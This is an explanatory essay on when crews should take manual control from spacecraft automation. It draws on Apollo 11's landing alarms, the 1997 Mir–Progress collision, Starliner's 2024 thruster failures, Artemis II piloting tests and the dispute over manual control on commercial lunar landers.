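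Perseverance's team later used a similar method, starting with dummy activities before letting the rover's planner run a full sol. A rendezvous mission has fewer chances to practise, but it could first fly to an empty point in space, then wait for people to approve each move closer to the real satellite. DART could not have done this because it had no way to receive their approval.

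## What crewed missions showed about taking over from automation

A crew aboard a spacecraft can usually take over from its software without waiting for a signal from Earth, which nobody could do for DART in flight. The results have been mixed. In 1969, Neil Armstrong steered the Apollo 11 lander past a field of rocks shortly after its computer raised a series of alarms. In 1997, a cosmonaut on the Mir space station was steering a cargo ship by remote control and crashed it into the station because he could not tell how fast it was approaching.

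### How Armstrong and the computer shared the landing

During the first Moon landing, the computer controlled the engine until touchdown, contrary to the popular story that it failed and Armstrong switched it off to land by hand. Eppler (2023), in *Apollo Lunar Landing Experience Report*, recommends Mindell's *Digital Apollo* as the best source on how Apollo's astronauts worked with their machines. Eyles (2004), who helped write the landing software, describes it in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*. The software divided the descent of about 12 and a half minutes into phases.

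| Phase | What the computer did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, from a height of about 15 km | Steered the lander and set the engine's thrust | Approved ignition and the use of radar data |
| Approach, from about 2.3 km | Steered towards a landing site and showed the commander where to look for it | Could move the site with a hand controller |
| Final descent, from about 130 m | Set the thrust to hold the chosen rate of descent, and held the lander's tilt steady between joystick inputs | Tilted the lander with a joystick and changed the rate of descent with a switch |

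Armstrong saw that the computer was taking the lander to a spot among big rocks, just short of a large crater. At about 200 metres, he took control of the lander's tilt so that it would skim over the rocks. Twelve seconds later, he began using the switch that changed the rate of descent by 0.3 metres a second with each flick, while the computer worked out the thrust. He chose where to land and how fast to descend, but only for the last fifth of the descent and always through the computer.

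NASA describes another program that would have let the pilot control the throttle as well. According to MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, astronauts never used the manual throttle during a landing.

Controllers once switched off a lunar module's computer, on an uncrewed test flight in January 1968, after the software shut down the engine because its thrust was building too slowly. Eyles explains that engineers had decided shortly before the flight to let fuel into the engine's pipes later than usual. The programmers could easily have made the software wait longer, but nobody told them about the change. Controllers then met the flight's main objectives by commanding the spacecraft from the ground.

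Sharing control also contributed to thrust swings of about 25% on both Apollo 11 and Apollo 12, which engineers began to understand only after Apollo 12. The lander's motion sensors sat about 1.2 metres in front of its centre of mass, so they moved up or down when the commander tilted it. The software treated this movement as a change in the lander's vertical speed and adjusted the engine to correct it. Incorrect data about the engine made the adjustments less stable. Tests therefore need to cover the pilot's and the computer's controls in use at the same time.

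### What the Apollo 11 alarms meant

The computer had to complete its main cycle of navigation, steering and display calculations every two seconds. A faulty connection to a radar that the crew would need only after leaving the Moon made the computer spend about 13% of its time counting meaningless signals. At the busiest times, it had no more than 10% to spare, so two seconds' work took at least 2.06 seconds. Unfinished calculations accumulated until there was no memory for a new one. The computer then raised a 1201 or 1202 alarm and restarted.

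The programmers had designed the software to survive a restart during a landing. Adler (1998) explains in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* that the computer resumed important jobs, such as steering, close to where they had stopped, and dropped others. The alarm showed that the computer was overloaded, but not that it had lost track of the lander's position.

Armstrong could not tell from the number 1202 what the alarm meant, so he asked Houston. Steve Bales, a guidance officer, had to decide whether to continue the landing. He had recently taken part in a review that judged a 1202 alarm safe unless it occurred too often or the lander left its planned path. Jack Garman, a computer specialist in a back room, advised him to continue. The crew got their answer about half a minute after the alarm.

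Practice had made that speed possible. Monash Lens' *Koos control* (2019) describes a simulation before the flight in which a 1201 alarm appeared and Bales had no idea what it meant. According to Hack the Moon, Garman had a handwritten list of the codes by the time of the real landing. In Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11*, Michael Collins, who was in orbit, recalls that he was still looking for 1202 in his checklist when Houston answered.

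Restarting helped less in the approach phase, because nearly all the remaining work was essential. Three alarms occurred within 40 seconds, and Armstrong took control of the lander's tilt 11 seconds after the last one. This reduced the computer's workload, and the alarms stopped. That was partly luck, because he took control to avoid rocks rather than to help the computer.

The alarms still did some harm. Armstrong said afterwards that he had spent the approach looking at his instruments instead of studying the landing site. But he had also timed landmarks as they passed his window and worked out that the lander would overshoot its target, which the computer had not detected.

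### Flying a cargo ship without knowing its speed

Vasily Tsibliev, Mir's commander, had much less information when he took control of an uncrewed Progress cargo ship on 25 June 1997. Progress ships normally docked automatically using a radar system called Kurs. Tsibliev was testing a backup, TORU, which let a cosmonaut on Mir fly the ship with hand controllers while watching pictures from the ship's camera. Kurs came from Ukraine, and after the Soviet Union broke up, Russia could no longer count on being able to afford it.

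*Collision in space*, an analysis of the human factors in the accident, explains how the test became so difficult. Cosmonauts had previously taken over within 200 metres of the station. In March, ground controllers had Tsibliev try it from 8 km, but the camera picture did not appear on his screen, and the ship missed Mir by an estimated 30 to 200 metres. Signals from the Kurs radar might have interfered with the picture, so controllers turned the radar off for the June test, which also left Tsibliev without measurements of the ship's distance and speed.

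He had to estimate both by comparing the station's image with a grid on the screen. The image's size is inversely proportional to distance, so it changes little while the ship is far away. The ship was closing at an estimated 6.5 metres a second when he took over, instead of the planned 5. The table shows how much the image would grow in ten seconds at each speed.

| Distance at the start | Growth at 5 metres a second | Growth at 6.5 metres a second |
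|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 m | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 300 m | 20% | 28% |

If the station filled 50 lines of the screen at 3,000 metres, its image would grow by about one line at either speed. By the time the difference was obvious, the ship would be less than a minute from the station.

The camera also showed the station from above, against moving clouds. NASA quotes Tsibliev as saying that Mir "looked very similar to the clouds below it". The Independent reports that the crew's handheld range-finder was useless because Mir's solar panels hid the ship. Turning the ship to keep Mir in view added to its speed, and its braking engines were weaker than usual.

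Tsibliev realised that the ship was approaching too fast when it was about 250 metres away, roughly a minute before impact. He braked and tried to steer clear, but the ship hit Mir's Spektr module at about 3 metres a second and punctured the hull. The crew had about 28 minutes to seal off the module before they would have to leave the station, and they did it in about 11.

### Whether the commander or the test was at fault

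Energia, the company that ran Mir, mainly blamed Tsibliev. *Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)* (Cowing, 1997) records the company's view that he started braking late, failed to stop the ship's sideways drift, and continued the approach instead of making the situation safe. Energia also admitted it was wrong to leave the flight engineer out of the operation. Thomas Stafford, a former astronaut who led the American side of a joint review, blamed decisions on the ground rather than crew error, according to Aviation Week's *Cosmonauts not to blame for Progress collision, Stafford says*.

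The joint review found no single cause. NASA's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* lists inadequate planning and safety checks, the missing measurements, a lack of radio contact with Moscow at the time of the collision, and possible fatigue. It says the crew had not practised docking in a simulator for five and a half months. *Collision in space* puts the gap at four months for Tsibliev. Mir had no docking simulator, and the one on Earth did not show the moving clouds.

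Tsibliev had also rested for only two days in four months of fires, leaks and breakdowns. The Independent reports that he had just finished a 12-night sleep study whose equipment kept him awake, and that controllers had refused to let him stop early. These details appear in the newspaper's report on a book by Bryan Burrough. *Collision in space* says the book takes the poetic licence of historical fiction.

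Simulations after the accident give some support to both sides. In them, several other final manoeuvres avoided the collision, as did doing nothing, so Tsibliev's last actions contributed to it. But when other cosmonauts tried a similar approach, some missed the docking port and others hit the station. Only one braked successfully, partly because he ignored the instructions, according to a television documentary quoted in *Collision in space*. Many of these simulations exaggerate the difficulty because they made the ship harder to control than it really was. Even so, the procedure was probably a bad one, since several trained pilots failed when they tried it.

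The joint review recommended against attempting such an approach in normal operations without measurements of distance and speed. It also called for a simulator aboard Mir, the flight engineer's help in every manual docking, and contact with mission control during experimental ones.

A simple measurement helped the crew recover from the collision. The impact set Mir spinning, and the loss of power shut down the equipment that would have steadied it. Michael Foale, the American astronaut aboard, estimated the rate of spin by holding his thumb up to a window and watching the stars move past it. He and the flight engineer radioed their estimates to Moscow, and controllers fired Mir's engines to stop the spin.

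### Starliner loses five thrusters

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had to fly Boeing's Starliner capsule by hand in June 2024 because its thrusters were failing as it approached the International Space Station. It was the capsule's first crewed flight. NASA released a report in February 2026 and called the flight a type A mishap, its most serious category, according to WLRN (2026).

Fault-detection software on Starliner monitored the thrusters and shut off any that seemed to have failed. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* quotes the investigation report's finding that the software shut off five during the approach. For a time, the capsule lost full control of its movement along three axes and its rotation about them.

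New Space Economy says that the crew piloted Starliner manually while controllers on the ground looked for a solution. The crew managed the capsule's motion with the thrusters that still worked. The controllers test-fired the five failed thrusters one at a time and recovered four, which allowed the capsule to dock.

A manual mode alone could not have restored full control, because a joystick commands the same thrusters as the autopilot, but it gave ground controllers time to work on the thrusters. Dividing the work between crew and ground suits a spacecraft in low orbit, where signals take a fraction of a second. A crew near Mars would have to fly the spacecraft and recover the thrusters themselves, or have software that could safely test and restart a thruster.

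Hand-flying can put extra demands on thrusters, but investigators found that it had not specifically contributed to the shutdowns. The thrusters had also given trouble on Starliner's two earlier flights, both uncrewed. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said that earlier investigations had stopped short of the direct cause or accepted the problem as unexplained. Wilmore and Williams therefore had to cope with a fault that engineers had been able to study after two earlier flights.

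Starliner needed manual control to help get its crew to the station. NASA later decided that the astronauts should return in a different spacecraft. The capsule flew home autonomously in September 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA report reveals the failures that left two astronauts stranded*.

### Flying Orion by hand on Artemis II

Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, tested manual control before the crew needed it. Software does most of the flying on its Orion capsule, including the large engine burns. About three hours after the 1 April launch, the crew took manual control and used the rocket's discarded upper stage as a practice target. They approached it and backed away for about 70 minutes, as NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* (2026) describes, while controllers monitored the capsule.

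The purpose was to assess Orion's handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can control it. *Orion Handling Qualities During ISS Proximity Operations and Docking* describes earlier simulator tests that collected ratings and comments from the people flying. Engineers planned to repeat such tests throughout the design process to fix problems early. A flight test can then show whether the real capsule behaves like the simulated one.

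Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen flew a second test on 4 April. Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026) reports that it lasted 41 minutes and compared two thruster modes, one controlling all six kinds of motion and the other only three. Managers cancelled a third test on 8 April to make room for a propulsion system test that required the capsule to stay steady.

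NASA says the first test was successful and produced valuable data, but as of October 2026 it does not appear to have published the pilots' ratings or a comparison with the simulator. Without those, outsiders cannot judge how well Orion handles. The tests also could not measure how well a crew would take over in an emergency, because the astronauts knew when they would take control and the capsule was working normally.

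### The rule on manual control and the lunar landers

A spacecraft must meet NASA's human-rating requirements before it can carry the agency's astronauts. The crew must be able to control the spacecraft's path and orientation by hand, except during parts of the launch when manual steering could do more harm than good. They must also be able to override automation when doing so would not itself cause a catastrophe. This ability is separate from steering, since an astronaut might cancel an automatic abort without touching the joystick.

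The manual control requirement is now in dispute for the commercial landers NASA plans to use on the Moon, SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon. A March 2026 audit by NASA's inspector general covered both landers and said, as quoted by ArcaMax, that "NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether the provider is meeting the intent" of the requirement. The audit describes manual control as a key element of the lander's certification and part of an essential strategy for crew survival.

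SpaceX has said it is committed to meeting the requirement, but NASA's tracking of the risk shows a "worsening trend", according to a passage quoted in *NASA and SpaceX remain at odds over Starship's manual lunar landing controls* (2026). Blue Origin had not yet settled the design of its manual controls. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* notes that shortly before the audit came out, NASA added a test flight in Earth orbit ahead of the first Artemis landing, but that this did not affect the audit's main points. Neither NASA nor SpaceX appears to have announced an agreement since.

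Apollo showed that "manual control" can mean several things. A crew might be able to choose a different landing site, control the tilt and rate of descent through a computer, or operate the throttle directly. If a lander only let the crew choose the site, software would still do the steering. NASA and SpaceX will need to agree on which of these kinds of control the rule requires, and which failures the crew should be able to survive by using them.

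### Whether a lander should have a manual mode

The main argument for a manual mode is that a crew may notice something the software has missed, as Armstrong did. The landing sites near the Moon's south pole are more dangerous than Apollo's. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports slopes of up to 20 degrees there, while NASA requires the landers to tolerate only 8. Starship is about 52 metres tall, so an 8-degree lean would move its top about 7 metres sideways. The audit adds that NASA could not rescue a stranded crew, which makes it more important that the crew can help themselves.

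The case against manual control is that people may judge the ground and the lander's motion less accurately than sensors do. From above, a 10-degree slope can look much like a 5-degree one, and the engine's exhaust hides the ground in the last moments. Dust distorted even Armstrong's sense of his sideways motion. People may also have too little time to react if a tall lander starts to tip. Manual controls can also be used by accident. Armstrong had planned not to move Apollo 11's landing site with the hand controller, but Eyles writes that Armstrong apparently did so once unintentionally.

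Whether a manual mode makes landing safer depends partly on how often crews take over unnecessarily. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the automation fails in 1 landing in 200, that each failure would cause a crash, and that crews prevent half of those crashes by taking over. Suppose also that crews take over unnecessarily in 1 normal landing in 100, and that a tenth of those takeovers end in a crash. The manual mode then reduces the risk of a crash from 0.5% to about 0.35%. If crews take over unnecessarily in 1 normal landing in 20, the manual mode raises the risk to about 0.75%.

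No one has yet flown enough landings to provide real data, so simulators will have to provide most of the evidence. An uncrewed demonstration can show how well the automation lands but not how well a crew would take over. In the meantime, a mode like the one Armstrong used seems a sensible minimum. It would let the crew act on what they can see while the computer keeps a 52-metre lander stable.

### What a takeover needs

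Apollo 11 and Mir differed most in the information that remained after a person took control. Armstrong kept the computer's measurements and its help with the engine, but Tsibliev lost his measurements because controllers had turned off the system that supplied them. Designers should therefore let pilots take control from automation without losing its sensors. Pilots also need an independent way to check those sensors, such as the landmarks Armstrong used, in case a sensor fault is the reason for taking over.

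Training has to include the particular failure and the people who will help with it. Tsibliev was an experienced pilot whose colleagues considered him among the best at operating TORU, but this did not prepare him for a long approach without distance measurements. Bales could not fly the lander from the ground, but he and Garman had already learned in a simulation that the alarm's meaning mattered. On a long mission, the crew would need to be able to repeat such exercises on board, since skills fade after launch.

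The time a person needs depends on what they have to do once they understand the problem. Half a minute was enough for Houston because the lander could continue safely while Bales decided. Tsibliev had about twice as long after he noticed the excessive speed, but the ship could no longer stop in the distance left. He had already been flying it for about a quarter of an hour, so taking over earlier would not have helped, but an alarm when the ship first exceeded its safe speed might have.

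A lander's crew could have help from Earth, as Apollo's did. The signal delay is short enough for a question like Bales's but too long for Earth to correct a tilt in the last few metres. Simulator tests could measure how quickly crews respond to each kind of failure, provided that the failures come without warning. Including some runs with no failure would also show how often crews take over unnecessarily.
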